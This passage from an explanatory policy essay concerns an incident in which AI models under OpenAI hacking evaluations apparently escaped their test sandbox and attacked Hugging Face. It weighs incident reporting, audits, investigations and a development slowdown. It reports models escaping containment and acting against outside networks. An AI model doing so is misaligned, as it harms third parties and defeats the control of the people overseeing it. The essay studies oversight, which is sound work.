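Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts may be partly right, since a researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR now have a reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with the assessors it has invited.

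### Who should hear about the next one?

A wider duty to report incidents is the easiest reform to defend. Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover incidents that reveal unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities or security failures, even if no one is hurt. They also want to let regulators adjust this list and demand more detail. They argue that under present laws, a government has to know whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk before it can require a report, even though it would need the report to find that out.

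OpenAI now holds a similar view. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach fell outside the law. OpenAI may want a stricter law partly because it would also bind competitors, but that isn't a reason to oppose it.

There are reasonable objections to mandatory reporting. Staff trying to stop an attack shouldn't have to spend the first day writing to a regulator, and a duty that covers every odd action by an agent would produce more reports than officials could handle. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Reporting may also put the labs that search most thoroughly at a disadvantage. Anthropic had attacks to disclose after going back through its records, while a lab that didn't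 search would have had none to report.

Arnold and Llerena answer most of this by suggesting a brief first notice, periodic reports for less urgent cases, and the option of anonymous, combined figures. These figures would help show whether attacks are becoming more frequent. They would not help a victim find out who had been inside its network, so a lab should have to notify victims separately and by name.

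Incident reports are useful only if someone can act on them. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* warns that even a reportable breach would give policymakers little more than a summary. Arnold and Llerena want agencies with investigative powers, expert staff and the authority to warn companies that share a weakness. A government response unit could have all three. If OpenAI had notified it, such a unit could have preserved the evidence in July and told Hugging Face whose agents it was fighting. States probably lack the expertise to run one, and a federal unit would need a clear division of labour with the FBI and the agencies that already respond to cyberattacks.

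METR's proposal for independent investigations would fill part of the same gap without a new agency, but the lab would still choose whether to give investigators access. METR also has an interest in the proposal being adopted, because it is one of the few organisations able to do the work. A full inquiry could take months, and the lab may have replaced the model by then, though METR suggests publishing narrower findings first.

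Two years before the breach, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The shutdown requirement might not have changed much, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run in June and decided not to. An auditor might have helped more by asking who had the authority to stop the run and when they were expected to use it.

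### Should development slow down?

Some people think that reports and audits cannot keep up with the models. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. Wiener and other lawmakers issued a similar call on 3 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders has asked for a pause. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, compared OpenAI unfavourably with a food company that stopped selling its lettuce while regulators investigated an outbreak of illness. He told KQED that OpenAI had warned that the same thing might happen again and carried on.

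The argument for a slowdown is strongest where labs have the least control over their models. If labs need months to repair their test environments and each new model is better at escaping than the last, slower progress would give them time to catch up. Relying on each lab to slow down by itself looks unwise. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger points.

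The usual objection to a slowdown is that other developers would carry on. Wiener himself doesn't ask for a full pause, because capable open models are already free to download and many come from abroad. A slowdown by American labs wouldn't remove those models, and it would narrow the lead that defenders now have from using the best ones. That is a serious drawback if the main worry is criminals. It matters less for unsanctioned attacks, because most of the known cases came from the American labs' own tests, which a slowdown would reduce.

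The fifteen attorneys general wanted OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking evaluations. That would have prevented another accident of the same kind, but if OpenAI had kept training and releasing models in the meantime, it would have known less about what they could do. Pausing training until the tests are secure would avoid that problem. However, it would be a far greater burden on the lab, and no US law currently lets a regulator order such a pause simply because a lab's sandbox fails to contain a model.
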